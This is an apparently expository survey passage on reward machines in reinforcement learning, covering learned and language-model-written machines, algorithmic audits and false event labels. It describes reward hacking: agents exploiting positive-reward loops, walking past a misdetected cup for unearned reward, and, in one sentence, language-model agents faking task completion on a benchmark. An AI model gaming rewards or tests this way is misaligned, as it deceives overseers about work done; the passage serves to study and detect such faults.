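Some of the agent's reward may come from outside the machine. In *ARM-FM*, the agent receives the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's reward. Parac and Ardon add a progress term, which rewards the agent when its estimated prospects improve. The term has a standard form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that never reaches the optimum. In one version, a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) estimates how close the agent is to the next transition. On two of their grid tasks, the estimates were sometimes too high and produced misleading rewards, a problem that nobody could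 have found by reading the machine.

### Machines learned from experience

Sometimes an agent receives rewards without being given the reward machine. For this case, *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that learns the machine and the policy together. It starts with a guess at the machine, and the agent acts on that guess. After each episode, the algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with those the guessed machine would have given. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for a new machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode.

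The new machine must also have as few states as possible. The algorithm checks whether any one-state machine fits the stored episodes, then any two-state machine, and so on. It writes each check as a large logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. The problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly, so Xu and colleagues also use faster approximate methods.

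A small version of the office task shows how a learned machine can overgeneralize. Suppose the first stored episode is {coffee}, {office}, with rewards 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits has one state and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, with or without coffee, although the episode only covers arriving with coffee. If the agent then goes straight to the office and receives 0, the algorithm stores that episode too. A one-state machine can't output both 0 and 1 for the same label, so the algorithm moves to two states, and coffee now leads from the first to the second.

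The two episodes still provide no evidence about mail, decorations or the four marked places. For each of these six events, the machine could go to either state from either state, so 4,096 two-state machines fit the evidence equally well, even ignoring differences in rewards. In some of them, mail has the same effect as coffee. A person who sees only the finished diagram can't tell which arrows the evidence required and which the solver happened to choose.

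More experience eliminates many of these machines but can't always leave just one because, as Xu and colleagues note, several machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on every label sequence that the environment permits but may differ on others. The office can produce only nine labels, so training on this map can test at most 18 of a two-state machine's 512 combinations of state and label.

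The remaining differences can matter for safety. Suppose that breaking a decoration gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A learned machine with no arrow for decorations also outputs 0 at that point, and because the episode ends there, the learner gets no evidence that an arrow is missing. A reader of the diagram might then conclude that breaking decorations is acceptable. If someone uses the machine in a building where episodes continue after a breakage, it will give the full reward for a delivery even if the agent broke decorations on the way.

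The method in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) would avoid this particular error. Its automata have one end state for success and another for failure, and the learner is given the outcome of each finished episode. An episode that ends with a broken decoration has to finish in the failure state, so the automaton has to account for the decoration. But this learner also looks for an automaton with the fewest states, and it revises the automaton only when the automaton misclassifies an episode. A mistake about something the agent hasn't encountered can therefore remain indefinitely.

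Learned machines work well for training. In a simulated driving task, Xu and colleagues' agent learned the best policy within 100,000 steps, while the methods they compared it with still earned almost nothing after up to two million. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' agents earned about as much on average as agents with handmade automata. Xu and colleagues also prove that their algorithm almost surely reaches an optimal policy in the limit if it can find a smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. None of these results requires the machine to be right about sequences that can't occur during training.

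The states of a learned machine have arbitrary numbers instead of names. Swapping two of the numbers gives the same machine, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues add rules to keep their learner from wasting time on such duplicates. The conditions on the arrows are still readable because people choose the events in advance. A reader can infer what state 3 stands for from the events that lead to it, but the learning process doesn't confirm that interpretation.

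*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that does without even the named events. It uses only a model of the environment and the agent's policy, which gives the agent's choices after each possible route. If the agent behaves differently on the same square after two different routes, those routes must have led to different machine states. A solver uses many such pairs to work out both the machine's transitions and the labelling function. The routes may need to be long. The proven bound on their length is the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed, which is 1,600 steps for 100 squares and at most four machine states.

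The solver identifies states and events only by number. On a grid, a person could look up which squares count as event 2 and perhaps recognize the coffee machine. This would be much harder in a robot's environment with thousands of states that have no obvious meaning. The method also relies on earlier techniques for the rewards. Shehab and colleagues aim only for a machine that produces the same optimal behaviour as the original in that environment. It may have different states, events and rewards, and could lead to different behaviour in other environments.

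In some learned machines, the same state and label can lead to several next states with different probabilities. Parac and Ardon describe work by Umili and colleagues that represents the reward machine as a probabilistic automaton to cope with unreliable labels. A reader can't follow a single arrow from each state and label in such a machine.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can write a reward machine with readable names for everything, which seems to solve the problem of bare numbers. In *ARM-FM*, a generator model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, then writes the states, transitions and rewards as text. A critic model either approves the machine or lists changes. After some rounds, the generator writes a short Python function to detect each event, which a critic also reviews. The generator also writes a plain-English instruction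 for each state, such as "pick up a blue key".

The instructions help human readers and also affect training. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction instead of the state's number, so it can reuse what it has learned about similar instructions. But the transitions determine the reward, so a reader who relies on an instruction that doesn't match its state's transitions will misjudge what earns reward.

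A person can take over from the critic in any round. People changed three of the seven listed groups of machines. In one, a person noticed that the machine made no allowance for the agent dropping its key. In another, a person advised the model to add intermediate rewards. For the robot arm tasks, the original rewards led the arm to grasp the object without moving it to the target, so a person rescaled them. This last fault showed in the agent's behavior, which suggests that reading the machine had not been enough to find it.

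No human reviewed the largest group of machines. The researchers asked various open models to write machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model judged whether the output was correct. Larger models did better, and some models were better at writing machines than at writing the code to detect events. But the researchers did not compare the judge's verdicts with anyone else's, and the judge and one of the best generators were both Qwen models. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how often any model is right than of larger models being more reliable.

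A careful reader can find faults in several of the machines printed in *ARM-FM*. The clearest is in the robot arm machine, whose rewards a person had adjusted. The machine gives 0.20 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 when the gripper grasps it. If the arm then loses its grip, the machine deducts 0.40 and returns to the start, but the arm keeps the 0.20 for approaching and can earn it again. Fifteen rounds earn 3.00, more than the 2.90 that the machine gives in total for a single pass from start to success.

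The paper sketches a proof that its machines do not change the best policy for the original task, as long as no loop has a positive total reward. It claims that all the machines in the experiments meet this condition, but the robot arm machine as printed has a loop with a positive total reward. Whether an agent would exploit this loop depends on how fast the arm can release and grasp the object, how long an episode lasts, and how much reward the environment itself gives for success.

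Other printed machines have faults of different kinds:

- In a task with two locked doors, the last step pays 0.3 for entering the goal room or 1 for picking up a ball. Both lead to the same end state, so an agent that enters the room first can no longer earn the 1.
- In a task where the agent must unlock a door and go on to a goal, the machine finishes as soon as the door opens. The model wrote a function to detect the goal, but no transition uses it, even though the critic's instructions prohibit unused functions.
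- In a Minecraft-like task, the agent collects wood, stone, iron and a diamond in turn. The machine lists the rewards for the last three under transitions that don't exist. Read literally, it pays for the wood and nothing else.

The agents nevertheless learned these three tasks. The environment's own reward may have made up for some of the faults, and the program that ran the Minecraft-like machine presumably did not interpret the list of rewards literally. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that a printed machine is correct. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, generated all of these machines, so newer models might well make fewer mistakes. The researchers call generated machines interpretable and easy to modify, but this is their own impression.

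Parac and Ardon check their generated machines more rigorously. Their language model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one shared vocabulary. For each task, it then writes a separate small machine for each independent goal, and a program combines these machines. The researchers compare the result with a machine written by an expert, which requires translating between the two vocabularies. The same language model writes the translations.

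When the model used the expert's vocabulary and wrote one small machine per goal, all 120 attempts matched the expert's machine. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 did. A single machine grows fastest when the robot can achieve the goals in either order, such as opening a drawer and a window, and the model failed all 30 attempts at three tasks of this kind.

The six malformed machines mentioned earlier came from attempts in which the model used its own vocabulary. A program can detect faults of this kind, such as two transitions that apply to the same label, without an expert's help. But the comparison with the expert's machines covers only the minimal sequences of up to 15 labels that lead to success. It doesn't cover the size of the rewards, which was the fault in the robot arm machine in *ARM-FM*. Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the expert's machines,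 so the agents' results don't test the generated ones.

Even a correct machine can mislead a reader about what the task requires. In Parac and Ardon's robot tasks, some machines have extra states, such as "unlocked", although the instruction was only to open the drawer and the window. These states help the system discount false reports that a drawer is open, since a locked drawer can't be. A reader could easily mistake unlocking for part of the task.

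Parac and Ardon do not report that anyone reviewed the generated machines by reading them. Their comparison requires an expert-written machine for the same task, and someone who already has one has little need for a generated one. For a new task, the language model's output would need another check, by a person or against separately stated requirements.

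## Checking the machine by algorithm

A program can find many faults in a simple reward machine from its transitions alone, without training an agent or knowing the map. Every check below takes the list of transitions as input, and some also need a second machine for comparison or a requirement written in a form a program can use. For a general reward machine, the same programs can examine the moves between states but not the reward functions.

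### One transition for every label

By definition, each pair of machine state and label has exactly one next state and one reward. But people write conditions on arrows instead of listing all 256 labels, and conditions can overlap or leave gaps. A program can find these faults by testing every label in every state and reporting those that match no arrow or more than one. For the office machine, this takes 512 tests. Each extra event doubles the number of tests, and a vocabulary of 30 events has about a billion labels. At that size, the program would instead use a solver to check, for each state, whether any label satisfies more than one condition or none.

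Overlaps are easier to find when each condition lists only events that must be present or absent. Two such conditions cannot both hold if one requires an event that the other forbids. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give this test for their automata, where it is needed only for arrows that lead to different states. In a reward machine, two arrows to the same state can also conflict, because they may carry different rewards.

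The office machine passes this test, but McIlraith's diagram for delivering both coffee and mail fails it because its first two arrows overlap in the same way as in Alechina and Logan's version.

Missing transitions are harder to judge because papers treat them differently. In Xu and colleagues' diagram of a machine for a car that must obey right-of-way rules, any label without an arrow leaves the state unchanged and outputs 0. Their faster learning algorithm instead sends missing transitions to a sink, a state with no way out, where the output is fixed but arbitrary. Raskin and Tsai (2024), in *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments*, define a "pre-Mealy machine", whose response to some inputs may be undefined.

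Suppose someone forgets the decoration arrow from u₁ in the office machine. If unlisted labels leave the machine in the same state, the agent can break decorations on the way and still earn 1 for the delivery. If they lead to a sink, the agent can no longer complete the delivery after breaking a decoration. The first convention also makes this check useless for finding omissions, because it treats every missing arrow as a transition back to the same state. Writing out every arrow is safer.

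### Reachable states and possible success

A search from the start state shows which states the machine can enter. The program marks the start state, then follows the arrows from each marked state and marks the states they lead to, until it finds no new ones. It then lists the unmarked states, which the machine can never enter. The program follows each arrow only once, so the search is easy even on a machine with millions of arrows.

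An unreachable state is usually a sign of a mistake in the machine. If the coffee arrow in the office machine led back to u₀ instead of to u₁, neither u₁ nor "delivered" would be reachable, and no label sequence would produce a nonzero reward. Someone who skipped the check might train an agent for days on a reward of 0 and wrongly blame the learning algorithm.

The same search run backwards finds dead ends. The program starts from the end states that count as success and follows the arrows in reverse. Success is no longer possible from any state it doesn't reach. For the office machine, the only such state it finds is "broken", which is correct. A person has to say which end states count as success and which dead ends are intended. Patrol tasks have no end states, so the program would start from the transitions that give positive reward.

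This check tests only whether some success remains possible, so a machine can pass even when most of the reward has become unreachable. The machine in *ARM-FM* that ends with a reward of either 0.3 or 1 passes because it reaches the same end state in both cases. A program that computed the highest reward still available from each state would at least show the two amounts side by side.

### Whether two machines pay the same

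A program can compare two machines by running them side by side. It starts with the pair of start states, feeds both machines each possible label, and compares the rewards. If the rewards differ, it returns the sequence of labels that led to the difference. Otherwise it records the resulting pair of states and repeats the step from each new pair until no new pairs appear. Two machines with four states each have at most 16 pairs, so with 256 labels the program makes at most 4,096 comparisons.

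McIlraith's slides contain a good test case because they give the task of visiting A, B, C and D both as code and as a diagram. The code's counter takes four values, so it converts directly into a four-state machine. On each step, the code runs four tests in order, and each test can use the counter value set by the one before. If the agent were at A and B at once, the counter would go from 0 to 1 to 2 in one step, whereas the diagram allows only one arrow per step. A comparison would therefore return a counterexample with a single label, {A, B, C, D}, for which the code gives a reward of 1 and the diagram gives 0.

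No square in the office has two marks, so this can't happen there. If the program tries only the nine labels that can occur, it finds four pairs of states, and the rewards agree in all 36 comparisons, so the code and the diagram are interchangeable in this office, though not in every building.

Published machines for the same task can differ in a similar way. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' coffee automaton, a label containing both coffee and office completes the task at once. On the same label, the office machine only moves to u₁, and the task is completed when a later label contains office.

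Comparison would also catch mistakes in a written description. Xu and colleagues explain their car machine in words as well as in a diagram. In the written version, a car that drives straight on along an ordinary road moves to the state for priority roads, where stopping at an intersection breaks the rules. A machine coded from that description would penalise a driver for correctly stopping at two intersections in a row. Comparing it with a machine written from the traffic rules would return this case as a counterexample.

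The side-by-side search is efficient because any disagreement shows up early. Xu and colleagues cite a standard theorem which implies that two machines with m and n states either agree on all sequences or disagree on some sequence of at most m + n + 1 labels. For two four-state machines the limit is nine labels, but trying all sequences of that length would still take more than 10²¹ runs, so the program should search pairs of states rather than sequences.

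When only attainable sequences matter, the program also has to track the environment. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for this case that grows exponentially with the number of environment states. For the 108 squares of their office and two four-state machines, it comes to about 3 × 10³³ steps. A simpler argument gives a much smaller bound. At each step, the run is at one square and each machine is in one state, which makes 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 possible combinations. If a run reaches the same combination twice, removing the steps in between leaves a shorter run that is still possible on the map and ends in the same disagreement. So the shortest disagreement takes at most 1,728 steps. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses the same idea of running two machines together and removing the cycles. The search requires a complete list of the moves possible on the map,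 including accidental ones such as slips.

Sometimes one side of the comparison is a program whose code cannot be inspected. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses random sampling when the two sides have no common representation. If 299 randomly drawn sequences all get the same rewards from both sides, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the two sides disagree on less than 1 percent of sequences drawn in that way. This is much weaker than a proof, because sampling that rarely produced labels with two marks could miss the disagreement over {A, B}.

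Hsiung and colleagues also define a looser standard, under which two machines are equivalent if they rank all sequences in the same order. That is too loose for an audit. A machine that deducts 0.1 for a broken decoration and one that deducts 100 both rank breakage lowest, then doing nothing, then delivery. But on the slippery floor described earlier, the agent would take the risky route under the first machine and the detour under the second.

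### A requirement about order in time

Many requirements concern the order of events, such as "no reward after a broken decoration". To check one, a model checker needs a monitor, which is an automaton that tracks the events the requirement depends on. In temporal logic, the example becomes "always, if the label contains a decoration, the reward is 0 on that step and every later step", where a decoration in the label means that one broke on that step. Software can translate such formulas into monitors, although a long formula can produce a very large monitor.

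This monitor needs two states, "intact" and "damaged". It starts in "intact", moves to "damaged" at the first label with a decoration, and stays there. The model checker forms the product of machine and monitor, like the product of environment and machine, so that each label moves both at once. A violation is any step that gives a reward and leaves the monitor in "damaged".

The search starts from (u₀, intact). From there, a label with neither coffee nor decoration changes nothing, coffee leads to (u₁, intact), and a decoration leads to (broken, damaged). From (u₁, intact), the machine can stay, deliver or break a decoration. These are all the pairs that the search finds:

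| Machine and monitor | Shortest label sequence | Reward on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| (u₀, intact) | none | none |
| (u₁, intact) | {coffee} | 0 |
| (delivered, intact) | {coffee}, {office} | 1 |
| (broken, damaged) | {decoration} | 0 |

Four machine states and two monitor states make eight possible pairs, but only these four are reachable. The machine is never in u₀ or u₁ while the monitor is in "damaged", so it can't reward a delivery after a breakage. The only transition with a reward leaves the monitor in "intact". Because the search covered every transition from every reachable pair, the requirement holds for label sequences of any length.

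McIlraith draws the machine with an arrow from each end state back to itself, with a reward of 0. With these arrows, the search continues after the delivery and finds a fifth pair, (delivered, damaged). Its reward is also 0, and the requirement still holds.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the product. For the office machine, the search examines six transitions. A machine with a thousand states and a monitor with ten would have at most 10,000 pairs of states, which a program can still search easily. A program would check the ten-item machine in a fraction of a second, while a reader would need about 14 hours.

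The result depends on which version of the machine an auditor checks. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Their shaped office machine gives a reward of 0.09 for each step of waiting before the agent gets the coffee and 0.1 for each step after. For breaking a decoration, it gives 0.9 before the coffee and 1.0 after. A model checker would report {decoration} as a violation, which it literally is. But an agent that waits forever without fetching coffee also collects a discounted total of 0.9, so breaking a decoration gains nothing over doing nothing, just as in the original machine. For a requirement of this kind, checking the machine before shaping makes more sense.

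### A missing condition

Suppose the designer leaves "no decoration" out of the delivery transition, so that its condition is just "office", as in Alechina and Logan's diagram. The 64 labels that contain both office and decoration then satisfy two conditions in u₁, and the check for overlaps returns the smallest of them, {office, decoration}. One arrow leads to "delivered" with a reward of 1, and the other leads to "broken" with a reward of 0.

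When a label matches both the decoration arrow and the delivery arrow, a program that runs the machine has to choose one, often whichever comes first in the file. If the decoration arrow takes priority, the machine behaves as it did before. If the delivery arrow takes priority, the model checker finds a new transition from (u₁, intact), in which the label {office, decoration} takes the machine to "delivered" and the monitor to "damaged", with a reward of 1. The model checker then returns the counterexample {coffee}, {office, decoration}.

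Furelos-Blanco and colleagues published a very similar example, an automaton for the coffee task with the condition "office" on one arrow and "decoration and not office" on another. No label satisfies both conditions, so the automaton passes the test for overlaps. Other checks are still necessary, because a label with both office and decoration matches only the "office" arrow, and the task counts as complete.

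The counterexample cannot occur on the original map, so an agent trained there would behave the same with or without the missing condition. The model checker still reports the counterexample because it checks every label sequence, including those that are impossible on the map.

For safety requirements, which state that something must never happen, this makes the check cautious. If no label sequence violates the requirement, no attainable one does, and the proof holds for any map that uses the same events. However, the check can raise false alarms. These are often useful because they reveal changes, such as adding a potted plant to the office, that would turn a harmless fault into a real one. A detector that mistakenly reports a decoration in the office would have the same effect on the machine.

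The same check can indicate that success is possible when it isn't. In the correct office machine, {coffee}, {office} leads to "delivered", so the task passes the check. But if a potted plant stands on the office square, every arrival at the office produces {office, decoration}, and no agent can deliver the coffee. The check doesn't test whether the environment can produce the sequence it finds. The checks for reachable states and dead ends have the same weakness, because they also look for a sequence in the machine.

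An auditor who has the map can settle both questions by adding it to the product. With 108 squares, four machine states and two monitor states, there are at most 864 combinations to search. Without a map, the auditor can give the model checker a list of events that can't occur together. The checker skips the labels that the list rules out, which removes many false alarms. The proof then depends on the list, which someone has to check again whenever the environment changes. It makes sense to run the check with and without the list, because a counterexample that disappears when the list is applied shows which fact about the building the reward machine relies on.

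### Loops that pay

A machine can satisfy every requirement about order and still reward an agent for repeating the same actions without making progress. Suppose the designer of the office machine adds a reward of 0.5 for picking up coffee, to encourage progress. The designer also adds an event for putting the coffee down, which returns the machine to u₀ so that the agent has to fetch it again. Each change looks sensible, but together they let the agent earn 0.5 repeatedly by picking the coffee up and putting it down.

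Whether this is worth doing depends on the discount for delay. At the earlier rate of 0.9 a step, with two steps to a cycle, each pick-up is worth 0.81 times the one before. Counting from the first pick-up, the total is

0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63.

Picking up the coffee and delivering it on the next step would earn 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. On the actual map, the office is three steps from the coffee, so the total would be about 1.23. The best policy is never to deliver. The loop earns more than delivering only if each cycle takes four steps or fewer.

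A program can look for such loops in two ways. The simpler one ignores the discount and adds up the rewards around each loop. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, detects whether any loop has a positive total without listing the loops one by one. Its running time grows with the number of states times the number of arrows. This check would have caught the loop that gains 0.20 a round in the robot arm machine in *ARM-FM*. It also tests exactly the condition that paper's proof relies on.

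The other way, an algorithm from Toro Icarte and colleagues, takes the discount into account. It treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label at every step. The value of each state starts at 0 and is repeatedly updated to the best total of immediate reward and discounted future value. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the results for reward shaping, but an auditor could use them just as well. For the machine with the loop, the values converge to 2.63 for u₀ and 2.37 for u₁. Delivery from u₁ gives a reward of only 1, so the best label there is "put down", which reveals the loop.

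Because the algorithm assumes that the agent can produce any label in one step, its values are upper limits. No agent in a real building can earn more than 2.63 from this machine, and it may earn much less if putting the coffee down takes many steps. The program again needs the map to calculate the true figure.

The two methods can disagree. In the shaped office machine, waiting earns a reward of 0.09 or 0.1 per step, so two loops have positive plain sums, although neither changes which policy is best. A loop can also sum to zero and still give the agent a small gain. If putting the coffee down carries a penalty of 0.5, the loop's rewards sum to zero, but the gain comes one step before the loss. With discounting, the agent gains 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 per round, or about 0.26 in total. That is less than the reward for a delivery, so the loop no longer matters here. Removing the gain completely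 would take a penalty of about 0.56.

Designers intend some loops to give rewards. McIlraith's machine for visiting A, B, C and D gives a reward of 1 for every lap and then starts again. Toro Icarte and colleagues' simulated running robot receives 1,000 for each lap between two points, and its reward machine has no end states. An algorithm can't distinguish these laps from the trick with the coffee, because in both cases the agent is rewarded for repeating a sequence of events. The designer has to list the intended loops, and the program can then report any others. A rewarded loop is especially suspicious in a machine that also has an end state for success, since it gives the agent a reason not to finish.

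Designers can also build machines that have no rewarded loops. Xu and colleagues describe a class of machines that give a reward of 1 for entering a marked final state and 0 for everything else. A final state may have an arrow back to itself, which gives no reward, but it can't belong to any longer loop, so no loop in such a machine can give a reward. The restriction also excludes patrol tasks and most intermediate rewards, so it suits only tasks that someone can describe by their end result.

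### Use in practice

None of these methods is new, and each needs little more than a graph search. Yet no one seems to have published a case of using a model checker to audit a reward machine itself. Parac and Ardon probably come closest by comparing generated machines with an expert's, but their comparison covers successful sequences and not the size of the rewards.

Related work usually assumes that the reward machine is correct and examines something else. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) uses Storm, a model checker for systems with probabilities, to compute the most that any agent could earn on average with the correct reward machine in two test environments: 9.884 for a treasure hunt and 0.383 for an office robot. A researcher can use these values to see how close a trained agent comes to the best possible result. An auditor could use the same calculation to look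 for faults. If the best possible agent earns far more than one that does the task as intended, as with 2.63 and 1.4 for the coffee, the machine probably rewards something the designer did not foresee.

Raskin and Tsai combine a reward machine with a temporal logic formula, but the formula applies to the controller they construct, not to the machine. The controller must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does, and within that limit it should earn as much reward as possible. For the office, the formula would include "never break a decoration". A missing condition in the reward machine would then do no harm, because the controller would never step on a decoration. The drawback is that deciding whether any controller can satisfy a formula may take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, whereas checking a finished reward machine against a small monitor is quick.

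In *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs*, Watanabe, Kori and colleagues (2025) apply the product construction to programs that make random choices. An automaton describes the acceptable sequences of events, and the method calculates how likely the program is to produce one. In their introductory example, the program stops with probability 3/4 at each round and otherwise flips a coin and repeats. The automaton accepts any run with at least one head. In the product, the program carries the automaton's state as an extra variable, and the probability of ending in the accepting state is 1/7. This method checks a program against an automaton, whereas an audit of a reward machine checks the automaton itself, but the mathematics is the same and the tools exist.

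### What a requirement can refer to

A model checker can test only requirements written in the machine's vocabulary. Suppose the people in the office want no reward for a delivery if the agent has spilled hot coffee on somebody. None of the eight events concerns people or spills, so this requirement can't be stated. "No reward after a broken decoration" is also narrower than it sounds, because the decoration event means only that the agent stepped on a certain square. If the agent breaks a vase by dropping the mail on it, the label stays empty and the proof still holds.

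Designers can add events to the vocabulary. If they added "spill", the model checker would return {coffee}, {spill}, {office} as a counterexample, because no condition in the machine involves spills yet. Trying to write requirements down is useful even before any program runs, because it shows which events are missing. But until somebody thinks of spills and builds a detector that reports them, these checks can't examine what the agent does with the hot coffee.

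## Whether the events reported to the machine are true

Even if the vocabulary contains every event that matters, a reward machine reacts only to what the labelling function reports. If the function reports coffee where there is none, a correct machine will reward the wrong thing. This can't happen in the office grid, where the function looks up which square the agent is on. A real robot would need a camera or other sensor to tell whether it was carrying coffee, and sensors make mistakes. Model checking doesn't find these mistakes, because it assumes the labels are correct.

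### One false report

Suppose the agent is in a corridor without coffee, and the detector mistakes a red cup on a shelf for coffee. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁. No arrow leads back to u₀, so later correct reports can't undo the error, and the state stays wrong until the episode ends unless the agent happens to pick up real coffee. In u₁, the policy has learned to head for the office, so the agent goes there empty-handed and earns a reward of 1. The true label sequence was {office}, which earns 0, but the machine received {coffee}, {office}.

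Other errors have different effects:

| Event | False report | Missed report |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | A visit to the office earns 1 without coffee | The machine stays in u₀ until the detector notices the coffee |
| Office | In u₁, the agent earns 1 wherever it is | The delivery earns nothing until the detector notices the office |
| Decoration | The episode ends with a reward of 0 | A delivery after the breakage still earns 1 |

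Errors about mail or the four marked places have no effect, because no condition in this machine includes them. An average error rate over all eight events would therefore be of little use to an auditor.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If the detector falsely reports coffee in 1 percent of steps, independently each time, a 100-step episode has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent chance of containing at least one false report. Over the ten steps of the shortest route to the coffee, the chance is about 10 percent, so an untrained agent that wanders for a long time will trigger many more false reports than a trained one.

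When an event is rare, even a good detector's reports are unreliable. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, describe each detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it reports an event that occurred, and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when the event did not occur. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a reported event is to be true. If both figures are 99 percent and the agent is at the coffee machine in one step out of 100, that probability is

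(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

Half of the coffee reports are false, although the detector is right 99 percent of the time.

### Errors that the agent can find

These calculations assume random errors, which are equally likely at every step. Detectors also make systematic errors. A detector may mistake the red cup for coffee every time the agent passes it, so looking again doesn't help. Training can make a systematic error much more frequent, because the agent learns to go wherever it earns reward.

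Suppose the cup is on one of the office's 108 squares and the detector is right everywhere else. In a test that covers all squares equally, the detector is wrong on 0.9 percent of them. But if the route past the cup to the office takes eight steps and a real delivery takes thirteen, the discounted reward for the false delivery is about 1.7 times that for the real one, using the earlier discount of 0.9 per step. The best policy is then to walk past the cup in every episode and never fetch coffee. The agent can learn this policy without any information that the cup is empty, because it only repeats what has earned reward.

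The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language-model agents tasks that offer shortcuts, and some agents produce the signs of a finished task without finishing it. The benchmark doesn't test reward machines, so it can't show how often a robot would learn to use the cup.

### When no machine fits the rewards

If the labelling function is wrong, there may be no correct machine to find. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example on a grid with two rows of five squares. The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering a square with an obstacle. The coffee is on the second square of the top row, and the office is on the fourth square of the bottom row. The faulty labelling function reports both coffee and an obstacle on the coffee square, and an office on the fourth square of both rows.

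The agent starts at the left end of the top row, walks to the fourth square and steps down into the office:

| Square | True label | Reported label | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, second | coffee | coffee, obstacle | 0 |
| Top row, third | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, fourth | none | office | 0 |
| Bottom row, fourth | office | office | 1 |

The machine for this task goes to its failure state at the false obstacle and outputs 0 at the end, although the agent earned 1. No other machine would solve the problem. Suppose the agent walks into the wall on its last move, so that it stays on the fourth square of the top row. The reported labels are exactly the same as before, but the true reward is now 0. A reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same labels, so no machine of any size can fit both episodes. (If every move had to change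 the square, a machine that kept track of odd and even steps could still tell the two apart.)

If two episodes have identical labels but different rewards, a learner that tries larger and larger machines, as Xu and colleagues' does, would never find one that fits both. But if an auditor knows the rewards are right, such a pair proves that the labelling function is wrong or that the vocabulary lacks an event the task depends on.

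Verginis and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates, for each square, how likely each event is to be true there. It learns the reward machine while updating these estimates with every sensor reading, and it treats an event as true when its estimated probability is at least 0.5. They prove that the algorithm eventually learns a correct machine and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that the estimated labels eventually become more likely to be right than wrong. Repeated readings can achieve this if errors are random, but with the red cup they would only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer.

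### Tracking a probability for each machine state

An agent can also keep a probability for each machine state instead of deciding which state the machine is in. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of handling uncertain labels. The agents received correct rewards during training but never saw the true labels, so labelling errors affected their estimates of the machine state but not their rewards.

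- The naive method treats the most likely label as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step, as if errors at different steps were unrelated.
- Temporal dependency modelling uses a model that estimates the machine state directly from the whole history.

In one test, a mining robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. At one square, it estimated a 30 percent chance of gold. Under independent updating, digging there twice raises the estimated chance of having gold to 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent, and further digging raises it more. But the square either has gold or doesn't, so digging there again doesn't improve the robot's actual chances. The agent trained with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same places before going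 to the depot. The naive agent typically dug at a square with an estimated 60 percent chance of gold, treated the gold as certain, and left with pyrite. The agent that used temporal dependency modelling dug at several different squares to improve its chances.

Independent updating failed in a similar way in a cleaning task. Each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent couldn't see which were done until it entered the kitchen. The method treated every step outside as a new chance that the chore was done. After ten steps, it would put the probability that each chore was done at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent. The agent wandered outside and left the chores undone.

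The naive method's most worrying failure was in a driving task. The agent's camera faced forward, so the agent couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed through the intersection. Because the light was red less than half the time, the naive method always concluded that the agent hadn't run a red light. The agent learned to reverse through the intersection even when the light was red. The true reward penalized this, but the agent's estimated machine state didn't record the violation. With either of the other methods, the agent waited for green.

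Temporal dependency modelling worked well in all four test environments, performing nearly as well as an agent with the true labels. Its main drawback is the training data it needs. Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states for each of the three larger environments, and a different reward machine would need a new model. They warn that some real transitions may be too rare to provide enough examples. Breaking a decoration could easily be one of them.

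Poor estimates don't always lead to poor behaviour. In a task where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, all three methods produced effective policies, although only temporal dependency modelling estimated the machine state accurately on randomly generated runs. The estimates were least certain near the distance at which the car counted as touching a pillar, and trained agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. Tests on random runs can therefore overstate the errors that matter for a trained agent, just as they can understate them in the cup example.

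### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

Parać and colleagues address the harder problem of learning the machine from unreliable labels. Their system gives each recorded episode a penalty that reflects how certain its labels are. It then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of the machine's length and the penalties for the episodes it gets wrong. By design, the system may therefore choose a machine that contradicts some of the evidence.

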